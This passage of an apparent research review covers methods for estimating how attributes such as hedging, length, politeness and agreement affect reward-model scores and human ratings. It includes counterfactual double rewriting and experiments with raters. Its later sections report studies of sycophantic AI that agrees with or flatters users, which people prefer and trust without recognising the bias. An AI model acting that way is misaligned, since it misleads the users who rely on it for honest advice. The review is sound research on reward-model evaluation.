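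With one rewrite, the estimated effect of the vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. With two, it is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, so the apparent two-point penalty came entirely from the typos.

### What the theorem proves

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions.

**Rewrite errors do not depend on direction.** Let ξ stand for all the features the rewriter may change by accident, such as spelling. After any rewrite, ξ must follow the same probability distribution, whether the rewriter added or removed the attribute. The errors may still vary from text to text.

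**Rewrite errors must affect the score additively.** The score must be a sum A(w) + B(ξ), where A depends on whether the attribute is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0) and on features that the rewriter never changes, and B depends on the features it may change. For example, correct spelling must add the same amount to a review's score whatever letter the review starts with.

For a response that originally had the attribute, the double-rewrite difference is

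[A(1) + B(ξ₂)] − [A(0) + B(ξ₁)],

where ξ₁ comes from the first rewrite and ξ₂ from the second. Since ξ₁ and ξ₂ have the same distribution, B(ξ₁) and B(ξ₂) have the same average. They cancel in expectation and leave A(1) − A(0). A perfect edit of the original would give the same difference, because its spelling and other features would be identical in both versions. The argument for responses that originally lacked the attribute is the same with the order reversed.

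The theorem also requires bounded scores, examples drawn independently from one population, and a population that contains responses both with and without the attribute. The estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are then unbiased, and their typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses halves it. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient, to show that the method can work in some circumstances. The theorem doesn't establish that real rewriters and reward models meet them.

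### Tests with a known answer

To check the method, Reber and colleagues built two semi-synthetic tests, which use real texts but control how strongly the attributes are correlated. In the vowel test, they added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel and varied the share of misspelled words. A review's first letter should have almost no effect on its score. As the typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

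The other test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier. The classifier estimates how positive a text is, so length should have little effect on its output. The researchers selected about 9,000 film reviews and varied how often the positive ones were long, from half the time to always. The naive estimate changed greatly as this correlation grew. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate barely changed.

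These tests show that double rewriting can remove a confounder that the simpler methods do not. But the vowel test suits the method, because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it changes the first letter. The test is therefore weak evidence about attributes such as hedging or sentiment, where the errors may depend on the direction of the rewrite. Another experiment varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, and the double-rewrite estimate of helpfulness again stayed nearly constant. But the true effect was unknown, and an estimate with a constant bias would also have stayed constant.

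### When the errors do not cancel

Suppose a rewriter drops a factual claim whenever it makes a response more hedged, but changes no facts when it makes one more confident. Suppose also that hedging lowers the score by 0.2 and losing the claim lowers it by 0.5. If a confident response with the claim scores 1.0, a hedged response with the claim scores 0.8.

| Original | Score of original | After first rewrite | After second rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
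|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1.0 | 0.3 (hedged) | 0.5 (confident) | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Hedged | 0.8 | 1.0 (confident) | 0.3 (hedged) | −0.2 | −0.7 |

Double rewriting gives the correct effect of −0.2 for the confident original, because the claim disappears in the first rewrite and so is missing from both compared texts. For the hedged original, the claim disappears only in the second rewrite, so its loss counts as an effect of hedging. With equal numbers of each kind of original, both methods give −0.45, more than twice the true effect.

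The answer about the criminal justice degree has a related problem. It scored 0.107 originally, 0.039 after one rewrite and 0.109 after a second, so the estimated effect of positive sentiment is 0.068 with one rewrite and 0.070 with two. The estimates agree because both rewrites changed the facts along with the sentiment. Agreement between the single and double estimates is therefore poor evidence that a rewrite changed only the intended attribute.

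The second rewrite can also fail to restore the attribute. In another of Reber and colleagues' examples, a user asked for hit songs and got a list of five. The "unhelpful" rewrite deleted the list, and the second rewrite offered an introduction to some songs but named none. The original scored 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. The single-rewrite effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043, but the double-rewrite effect is 0.009, because the second rewrite is hardly more helpful than the first.

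Errors may also build up from one rewrite to the next. Belem and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase. Double rewriting cancels a change that happens once and then persists. But suppose every rewrite adds confidence that raises the score by d points. The estimate is then too high by d for responses that started with the attribute and too low by d for those that started without it. If a share p started with it, the bias in the ATE is (2p − 1)d, which is zero when p is one half. Starting with equal numbers of both kinds is therefore an easy way to protect against steady drift, though not against the hedging problem above.

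Better instructions to the rewriter improve averages more than individual pairs. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning and certainty and to avoid unsupported content, the models raised certainty about as often as they lowered it in paraphrases of scientific findings. But about 40% of the paraphrases still changed the level of certainty.

Additivity can also fail. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.5 to the score of a well-spelled answer but nothing to the score of an answer full of typos. If half the originals are full of typos, the true average effect is 0.25. If the rewriter fixes every typo, RATE's estimate will be 0.5, which is the effect in polished text. That estimate may still be more useful if the reward model will mainly score polished text from a language model.

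### Do the errors also cancel for human readers?

Raters and reward models can judge the same rewrites, so any dependence on direction affects both. Additivity, however, may hold for a reward model but fail for people. For example, a rater who finds a factual error may reject a response whatever its tone, while a reward model may subtract a fixed amount for the error.

The measured effect of an attribute also depends on the scale used for the human judgments. Suppose raters compare each version with a fixed third response, and a polite tone adds 0.41 to the log-odds of choosing it. If the version would otherwise win half the time, politeness raises its share from 50% to 60%. If the rewriter's polishing has already raised that share to 90%, politeness raises it only to about 93%. When both versions have been polished equally, the difference in their log-odds therefore reflects politeness alone,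 while the difference in percentage points also depends on the polishing.

It also takes many pairs for the errors to cancel. If each rewrite adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two rewrites has a standard deviation of 1.41s. The standard error of the average is then 0.009s over 25,000 pairs and 0.14s over 100 pairs. Human experiments are usually closer to the smaller size. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who showed doubly rewritten pairs to raters, collected three judgments on each of 100 pairs per attribute. Using the same pairs for the model helps only if the errors affect the model's scores and the raters' judgments equally. If leftover polish raises the raters' judgments by 0.3 and the model's scores by 0.8, it adds 0.5 to the effect gap for an unrelated attribute.

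An experimenter can look for these problems by asking raters to choose between an original and its double rewrite. The two should have the same amount of the attribute, so if raters consistently prefer one, the rewrites contain errors that people care about. The experimenter could also repeat the vowel test with raters to find out whether the errors cancel. If the effect estimated from their choices changes as typos become more common in one group of originals, the errors do not fully cancel for people.

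### Checking the pairs

A manipulation check tests whether the edit changed what readers perceive. One group of readers rates how hedged each version sounds, and a different group chooses between the versions, so that the question about hedging doesn't influence the choices. The first group should also rate qualities the edit should leave unchanged, such as warmth and clarity. Each pair needs several readers because readers often disagree. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

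The check should cover both directions of rewriting, because RATE relies on the two having similar errors. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests both adding and removing an attribute, and uses two language models to score from 1 to 10 how well each rewrite changes the target attribute while preserving the rest of the text. Repeating the experiment with several rewriters, including people, shows whether the effect depends on one rewriter's habits. Similar results across rewriters are weaker evidence if the rewriters share a habit, such as making claims sound more certain.

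Edited texts need a separate check that their facts haven't changed. *DynaCF* automatically discards edited responses that share too few words with the original and, in some domains, those that don't preserve its numbers. Such a filter could still accept a change from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", an example from *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026). Kaliutau changed one such qualifier in each of 80 passages and asked four language models whether the meaning had stayed the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when only the qualifier had changed, and 60 of 77 when another model had also reworded the surrounding sentences. With a checklist that mentioned qualifications and frequency, it wrongly approved only 1 of 78 reworded passages. All four models showed the same pattern, but the study didn't measure how often the checklist leads them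 to reject accurate paraphrases.

Experts can review the pairs that matter most, following the example of *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), which edits papers to introduce flaws in their reasoning. Its annotators saw each edit highlighted and judged whether it affected the paper's soundness, was plausible and was minimal. They disagreed on 40% of the edits to conclusions, partly because it was unclear whether inserting a word such as "significant" made a statistical claim. For AI responses, experts should compare the two rewrites with each other as well as with the original, since a fact missing from only one of them biases the estimated effect. An experimenter who drops faulty pairs has to drop them from both the human and the model estimates, and the result then applies only to the remaining prompts.

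## Experiments on raters: confident and hedged wording

A writer can state the same claim firmly or tentatively, and the choice may affect whether people like an answer, believe it and act on it. A user may like a clear answer without believing it, or believe it but still check it because a mistake would have serious consequences. Developers train reward models on raters' choices between responses, which record liking. Belief affects those choices only indirectly, for example when a rater misses an error and so prefers the response that contains it.

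### Assertive text and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides errors from raters. They asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In some runs they added an instruction to write assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. For assertive answers, they told the model to write as if it knew the topic very well. For cautious ones, they asked it to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if the topic were unfamiliar. Raters saw the prompts and outputs, but not the added instructions.

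The experiment produced 1,500 outputs and 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group marked errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A third rated assertiveness and complexity.

A hidden instruction could also change how many errors a text really contains. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rate. The table, which leaves out refusals, shows the share of outputs with a factual error and the share that misrepresented something in the request.

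| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: authors | Misrepresentations: crowdworkers | Misrepresentations: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive text, where the authors found the most. The share of outputs that crowdworkers marked as having factual errors was lower than the authors' share by 16 percentage points with no instruction, 22 with the assertive instruction and 5 with the cautious one. The gap varies partly because a text with more errors gives raters more to miss. But with no instruction, crowdworkers marked errors 21% as often as the authors did. At that ratio they would have marked 5.2% of the assertive outputs, and they marked only 2.2%.

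The authors' rates are less precise than the crowdworkers'. If the 300 checks were spread evenly over the five versions, each of the authors' rates is based on about 60 texts, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three texts. The authors also knew what they were testing. The experiment's evidence that an assertive instruction makes models less accurate is therefore weaker than its evidence that crowdworkers report fewer errors in assertive text than in cautious text.

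Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.4% of the complex outputs and 5.1% of the simple ones.

Raters' general impression of a response may influence their judgments about its facts. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked these responses as less factual, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

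The assertive instruction raised quality scores slightly, and the cautious instruction led to the lowest scores. These are effects of the instructions, because the researchers controlled them. Hosking and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.68 between an output's assertiveness and its quality, but this doesn't show that assertiveness raises quality scores, since a good answer may sound assertive because it is good. Raters in the third group judged how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and they might call a response persuasive simply because it answers the question well.

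Raters found Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the models differed in more than their training.

### What the cautious instruction changed besides tone

An effect of the instruction on raters' preferences may not be an effect of tone, because the instruction can also change a response's content. Asked how to make sloe gin, the model Command 52B gave a recipe when instructed to be assertive. When instructed to be cautious, it wrote that it didn't know much about making sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater may have preferred the recipe because it answered the question, regardless of its tone.

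The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals because raters find their errors hard to judge, and they report that including them gives similar conclusions. But excluding refusals can itself lower the measured error rate. Suppose a model makes errors in 20 of 100 answers. Under a cautious instruction, it refuses the 24 hardest questions, which account for 10 of those errors. The other 76 answers contain 10 errors, a rate of 13%, although no answer has become more accurate. Including the refusals would not solve this, because a refusal makes few claims that could be false. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts that the model answered under every instruction.

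The cautious answers that remained tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and an answer with five has a 10% chance. The lower error rate that the authors found in cautious text is therefore not evidence that each claim was more reliable. Shorter answers are also easier to check, which may explain some of the extra errors that crowdworkers found in them.

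### Tone and belief

An experimenter can separate the effects of tone and content by planting errors in a text and varying its wording independently. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 crowdworkers. Each participant read one AI explanation of whether the conduct in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers randomly assigned each explanation hedged wording ("might", "perhaps"), neutral wording or confident wording ("definitely", "without doubt"), whether or not it contained an error.

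| Wording | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording reduced error reports but had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. The percentages for error reports appear to include false alarms, because participants reported an error in about 58% of the flawed explanations and 16% of the sound ones. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, without making them worse at telling flawed from sound reasoning.

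The lack of an effect on agreement is also weak evidence. Participants who reported a planted error agreed with the verdict 0.78 points less than those who missed it. If tone affected agreement only by making errors harder to notice, a 10-percentage-point fall in detection would raise agreement by about 0.08 points. Each average has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the experiment could not have detected a change that small.

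Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured changes in belief directly. Their 304 participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion. They then read an AI response and gave a second rating. A language model had rewritten each plain response into a hedged version and a confident version, under instructions meant to keep the content the same.

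On average, participants moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after a confident one. Plain and confident responses both moved beliefs significantly more than hedged ones, but only plain responses made people significantly more likely to change sides. Adding words like "possibly" to plain text reduced the average shift, but adding words like "undoubtedly" did not increase it. An experiment that compared only hedged with confident text would miss that plain text had the largest effect.

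On the factual claims, the AI was always right, so when it hedged, people's beliefs moved less towards the truth. If it had been wrong, the same reaction would have protected them from a false belief. We can't judge whether the effect of tone on belief was good or bad without knowing whether the answer was correct.

Any signal about confidence may also make readers doubt an answer. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 Americans, some of whom saw AI search answers with colours that marked how certain the AI was. The highlighting lowered both trust and willingness to share the answer, whether the confidence it showed was high or low. However, one version marked only uncertain passages and the other marked both certain and uncertain ones, so no group saw signs of high confidence alone. Hedged sentences may also work differently from coloured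 highlighting.

### Tone and action

Belief and action can differ when people have another way to find the answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave people hard geography questions and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants said whether they would rely on the AI or look the answer up. They never saw the answer, so its content could not influence their choice.

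Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and everyone also did the task in English. Participants relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure pools all three groups, so its gaps from the other figures reflect differences between people as well as between languages. The researchers therefore also compared the same people across their two languages. Japanese speakers relied more on replies in Japanese than in English at every level of confidence, including hedged replies. German speakers relied less on strongly worded replies in German than in English, and French speakers responded similarly in both languages.

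A translated hedge may therefore discourage reliance less than the original does. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the reliance rates by the share of strongly worded answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong on a separate set of exam questions. This gave a 7.5% chance in English, and an 11.7% chance in Japanese, that a person would rely on a wrong answer given in strong wording. Raters' reactions to English hedges are thus a poor standard for judging reward model scores on Japanese text.

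Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied whether hedges help people reject mistakes. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to find and place it. The 210 participants took the person's side. At each turn they judged how confident the AI sounded and how likely it was to have chosen the right piece, then said whether they would accept the move, undo it or ask for more information. The AI had chosen correctly on only about 36% of turns. Each participant saw one version of the messages:

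| AI's message | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges chosen from the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

The description made people accept wrong moves less often without making the AI sound any less confident. They had used the information about the piece in the message, rather than the message's tone.

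In the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. Acceptance fell from 59% to 34% on the hedged wrong moves. It also fell from 51% to 37% on the unhedged wrong moves, perhaps because the hedges made people more careful throughout. Acceptance of correct moves did not change significantly.

A real system does not have the correct answers, so for the fourth version Poelitz and colleagues asked the AI to divide its belief among the available pieces and added a hedge whenever that belief was spread widely. On the wrong moves that received a hedge, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.22), but with about 42 people in each group, a real effect of that size is still possible. On the correct moves that received a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, though the researchers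 did not test this difference separately.

The AI's own hedges carried very little information. Of the 42 turns that received one, 29 (69%) were wrong. Since about 64% of all turns were wrong, hedges placed at random would have fallen on wrong turns nearly as often. People who saw these hedges accepted correct moves only 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 37 points for people who saw the accurate hedges. Both kinds of hedge made the AI sound equally unsure, so the difference came from where the hedges appeared. The participants were reacting to recordings, whereas people in a live task could ask questions and learn over time how far to trust a hedge.

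### When is it a mistake to penalise a hedge?

Suppose an AI answers 80% of questions correctly. It hedges on a quarter of its answers, and half of those are correct. It states the rest plainly, and 90% of those are correct. The reader loses 10 points for using a wrong answer and 2 points for looking up the right one.

| What the AI does | What the reader does | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
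| Never hedges | Uses every answer | 2.0 |
| Never hedges | Looks up every answer | 2.0 |
| Hedges on its less reliable answers | Looks up only the hedged ones | 1.25 |
| Hedges on a random quarter of answers | Looks up only the hedged ones | 2.0 |

A reader can reasonably prefer the plain answers because they are more often correct, but deleting a hedge does not make an answer more reliable. If the AI drops all its informative hedges, the reader's average loss rises from 1.25 to 2.0. So it is reasonable to score an answer lower because it is likely to be wrong, but it is a mistake to score the same claim higher because its hedge was removed. Random hedges do not reduce the reader's loss, so removing them does no harm.

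Ordinary preference data confound hedging with answer quality, so a reward model can learn to penalize "I'm not sure" even if raters rejected those answers only because they were weaker. In a counterfactual pair, the two answers differ only in the hedge, so any penalty is for the hedge itself.

The average effect of a hedge isn't enough to judge that penalty. If raters know the answers, a hedge might make them 10 percentage points less likely to choose a correct answer and 10 points more likely to choose a wrong one. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the average effect on raters is zero. A reward model that ignores hedges also has an average effect of zero, so the gap between the two would be zero even though hedges affect the raters' choices and not the model's scores. The experimenter should therefore estimate the gap separately for correct and incorrect answers.

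Park and colleagues' design, which varies tone and errors independently, could supply the texts for such a test. Participants would need to say which response they prefer, because a reward model learns to predict preference rather than agreement or trust. They should also choose without first searching for errors, unless the raters who produced the training data did so. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from their error-checkers and from a separate group. The error-checkers' scores were more strongly correlated with almost every type of error.

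## Experiments on raters: formatting, length, politeness and flattery

Formatting, length, politeness and agreement with the user can all change how people rate an answer, even when its facts stay the same. Raters may have a good reason, since a numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow. But a list can also make a careless recipe look better than it is. A reward model that scores lists highly will match the raters in either case, but users benefit only when the list makes the recipe easier to follow.

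### Telling a reading benefit from a false signal

An experimenter can separate a format's usefulness from the appeal of its appearance by measuring what readers do with a text as well as how they rate it. Suppose some readers get a set of instructions as a paragraph and others get the same instructions as a numbered list. If the list helps, more of the people who get it should complete the task, or they should complete it sooner. The experimenter can then put two steps in the wrong order and ask new readers to rate both layouts. A list that helps people read may also help them spot the mistake, so its advantage in the ratings should shrink. If the list raises the rating of the faulty instructions as much as it raised the rating of the correct ones, raters are probably rewarding its appearance.

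Another check is to ask about clarity and accuracy separately. A list can make facts clearer, but it can't make them more accurate.

There is little randomised evidence on how lists, headings and bold type affect human raters, though the evidence on length is better. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human choices on structured rewrites, but choices alone can't show whether the structure helped the raters or merely impressed them.

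### Length and planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions. Half the answers had about 100 words and half had about 50. Some were correct, while others contained deliberate factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Wu and Aji reviewed every answer and edited those that didn't follow the instructions.

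A group of 377 American crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Twenty "experts", who had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but no special knowledge of the topics, judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Raters could declare a tie.

Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings, which come from chess. The Elo scale uses the Bradley–Terry formula with a different unit, so 174 Elo points equal one point of log-odds. A lead of 100 Elo points predicts a score of 64%, counting a tie as half a win.

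| Answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Bad grammar | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

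Crowdworkers and experts both rated the longer answer higher in every row. Among crowdworkers, halving a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding three major factual errors lowered it by only 66. From these ratings, a long answer with three major errors would be expected to score 58% against a short correct one. Among experts, halving the answer lowered its rating by 133 points and adding the major errors lowered it by 270, so the long answer with errors would be expected to score only 31%.

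The lost 50 words mattered nearly twice as much as three major errors to the crowdworkers but only about half as much to the experts, so a reward model can't match both groups. However, the experts' figures are imprecise because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. A gap of 100 points between two of their ratings could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4 wrote each version separately, so the longer answers could also include more content. Raters who preferred the 100-word answer may have wanted the extra advice. The result therefore combines the effect of length with the effect of the added content. *Aligning Model Evaluations with Human Preferences* (Daynauth and Mars, 2024) has the same problem and provides weaker evidence, since it reports only that models with longer outputs tended to win more comparisons in a productivity app.

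Wu and Aji also asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, crowdworkers gave long correct answers 1056 points, short correct answers 963, and short answers with several major errors 955, so they responded much more to length than to real errors. The experts also rated the long correct answers as more accurate than the short ones, by 1180 to 1040. Extra detail can make an answer more helpful, but it can't remove errors from an answer that has none, so at least part of the preference for length seems not to reflect real quality. Some raters may have taken "accurate" to include completeness, which Wu and Aji could have checked by padding the short answers with repetition.

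### Politeness in text

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) uses a standard distinction from linguistics between positive politeness, which builds rapport through compliments and signs of interest, and negative politeness, which avoids imposing on the listener, for example through hedges and indirect requests. An instruction to make a response more polite could therefore add compliments or hedges, which may affect raters differently.

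*Can You be More Social?* (Papangelis, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether politeness makes a reply seem more suitable. The researchers trained a small language model, with an adjustable politeness setting, on text messages between a ride-sharing company's support staff and new drivers. For each of 200 driver messages, the model wrote one reply at the original setting and another with politeness raised by one standard deviation. Three crowdworkers judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority answer.

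The crowdworkers found the enhanced reply more polite in 44% of pairs and the original more polite in 13%. In the rest, they either could not tell or did not reach a majority. They considered 35% of the enhanced replies appropriate, compared with 34% of the originals. Raters therefore saw the difference in politeness, but it did not noticeably affect whether they thought the reply addressed the driver's message.

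This is weak evidence that politeness doesn't affect preference. If the two sets of judgments were independent, the one-point difference would have a margin of error of about nine points. The workers also gave yes-or-no answers on whether each reply was reasonable and appropriate, so a rater could say yes to both replies and still prefer the polite one. The model's replies were often poor, and changing the setting could change their content. In one example, one reply offers a list of inspection sites and the other promises to send a link to the nearest site.

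Raising the model's positivity did not significantly change how positive its replies seemed to crowdworkers, who judged the enhanced reply more positive in 28% of pairs and the original more positive in 35%. The researchers used a program that measures positive sentiment, which may not be what people mean by an upbeat tone.

Papangelis and colleagues also analysed real messages from the company's human staff. A message one standard deviation more polite was 3.8 percentage points more likely to get a reply within a day, while one that was one standard deviation more positive was 4.7 points less likely. Among messages that contained a question, these differences fell to 1.6 and 0.4 points, so the kind of message explained much of the apparent effect of tone. Even the smaller differences may not be causal, because staff chose the wording themselves.

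Zhao and Hawkins studied preference directly, but they compared feedback written by people and by models instead of adding politeness to a fixed text. They asked 156 people and three language models to write feedback on performances such as a piano recital. They told the writers to be informative, kind, or both, or gave them no goal. Another 156 people then chose between human and model feedback, and preferred the model's in 66% of trials. The models hedged and used indirect language more than the human writers did, even where people tended to build rapport. But the texts also differed in other ways, so we can't conclude that evaluators liked the extra hedging.

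In a second comparison from the same experiment, evaluators saw two responses from the same kind of author, one written for the stated goal and one for a different goal. They chose the matching response about 66% of the time when humans wrote the responses and 75% when models did. So the same wording can be better or worse depending on whether the speaker is trying to inform or to comfort.

### The halo effect

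In psychology, a halo effect occurs when a general impression influences judgments of specific qualities. For example, a person who likes a waiter's manners may decide the waiter is good at the job. The accuracy ratings in Wu and Aji's experiment could reflect a halo effect of response length, and Hosking and colleagues' raters may have shown a halo effect when they marked off-topic responses as less factual.

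*The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) reports a large effect of manners on perceived competence. Each of 24 students at a Swedish university sat with a researcher who played a fellow customer, while a remotely controlled robot took their order and brought it. The robot and the researcher were each polite in two of the four scenes and rude in the other two. On a five-point scale, the students rated the robot's competence at 4.27 when it was polite and 2.57 when it was rude, although it delivered the order in both cases.

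The difference in competence ratings between the polite and rude robot was larger when the customer was polite. With a polite customer, the robot's competence rating was 4.50 when it was polite and 2.32 when it was rude. With a rude customer, the ratings were 4.05 and 2.82. The students also found the robot's rudeness more justifiable when the customer had been rude first.

The scenes differed in more than manners. When the polite customer asked how long the cheesecake would take, the rude robot replied that it would take as long as it took. Refusing to answer the question is poor service as well as bad manners, so the robot may have deserved some of its lower competence rating. The robots' gestures also differed. The study had no neutral robot for comparison, so it is unclear whether politeness raised the rating or rudeness lowered it.

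For other reasons too, this effect may not be the same size for chatbot answers. Courtesy is a larger part of a waiter's job than of explaining a tax rule. The students had little else to judge the robot by, whereas a rater can read the answer and compare it with another one. Two chatbot answers will also usually both be civil, so they differ much less in politeness than a polite robot and an openly rude one. The robot experiment is still a reason to test for a halo in ratings of text.

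Halos do not affect every judgment. Raters found the polite replies to drivers no more appropriate than the originals, possibly because it is fairly easy to see whether a reply addresses a message. Competence and accuracy are harder to check, so raters may rely more on their general impression. If so, the halo should be smaller among raters who know the subject, which an experiment could test by giving the same pairs to specialists and non-specialists.

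### Courtesy and agreement

Flattery often combines a courteous tone with agreement, but either can occur alone. A reply can thank the user for a thoughtful question and then explain why they are wrong, or it can endorse their opinion in a flat, formal voice. Researchers use "sycophancy" for AI that praises users or agrees with them too readily, so the measured effect of sycophancy depends on whether an experiment changes the praise or the agreement.

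Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how much AIs agreed with users while giving every AI the same instructions about tone. One AI supported the user's views, another presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a third challenged the user. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly with all three, unlabeled and in random order, and said which they would most like to continue with. They chose the agreeing AI 54.6% of the time, against 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

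In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 391 people to discuss a personal problem with the agreeing or the neutral AI. The agreeing AI scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on esteem support (validation and recognition of one's strengths). For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and not significant. Agreement thus made people feel better supported without making the advice seem more informative. A single overall preference would not record this distinction, so a reward model trained on it would learn only that the agreeing response was preferred.

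Users may perceive different tones even when AIs are given the same instructions about tone. An AI that supports someone's views will probably sound warmer than one that lists objections, even if it gives no extra compliments. To separate the effects of agreement and tone, researchers have to vary tone as well as agreement.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 804 people and four personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, where voters had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Participants imagined being the writer and read one AI reply, which told them they were either in the right or in the wrong, in either a warm, informal style or a machine-like one. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI that either defended or criticised their behaviour.

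Participants rated the quality of the agreeing replies about 9% higher in both experiments. They also said they were 13% more likely to use the agreeing AI again. Yet they were about equally likely to describe either AI as objective or fair, so many did not seem to recognise the agreement as a bias.

These figures compare replies that approve of the user's actions with replies that condemn them. The critical AI in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people would like such replies. A neutral reply might have scored nearly as well as the agreeing one, or better, so the 9% doesn't measure the benefit of adding agreement to an ordinary answer.

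The warm style had little influence on whether participants thought they were in the right, but it reduced how much agreement improved their opinion of the AI. With the machine-like style as the baseline, the reported coefficients imply that agreement raised the stated likelihood of using the AI again by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale in that style, but by only 0.26 points (0.83 − 0.57) in the warm style. Agreement raised trust in the AI's moral character by 0.61 points in the machine-like style and by practically nothing in the warm one.

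Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern with compliments. They randomly assigned 224 Americans to discuss self-driving cars with one of four AIs. Each began with a balanced overview, after which it either adapted to the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides. It was also either full of praise or neutral in tone. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7:

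| Tone | Keeps presenting both sides | Adapts to the user's opinion | Effect of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 | +0.38 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 | −0.48 |

Adapting had almost no effect on authenticity when averaged over the two tones. In written comments, many participants who used the complimentary, adaptive AI found it too agreeable, and one compared it to a "yes man". One participant who used the neutral, adaptive AI thought it had agreed because his arguments were good. Agreement may therefore be more persuasive without praise, because the user has less reason to suspect an ulterior motive.

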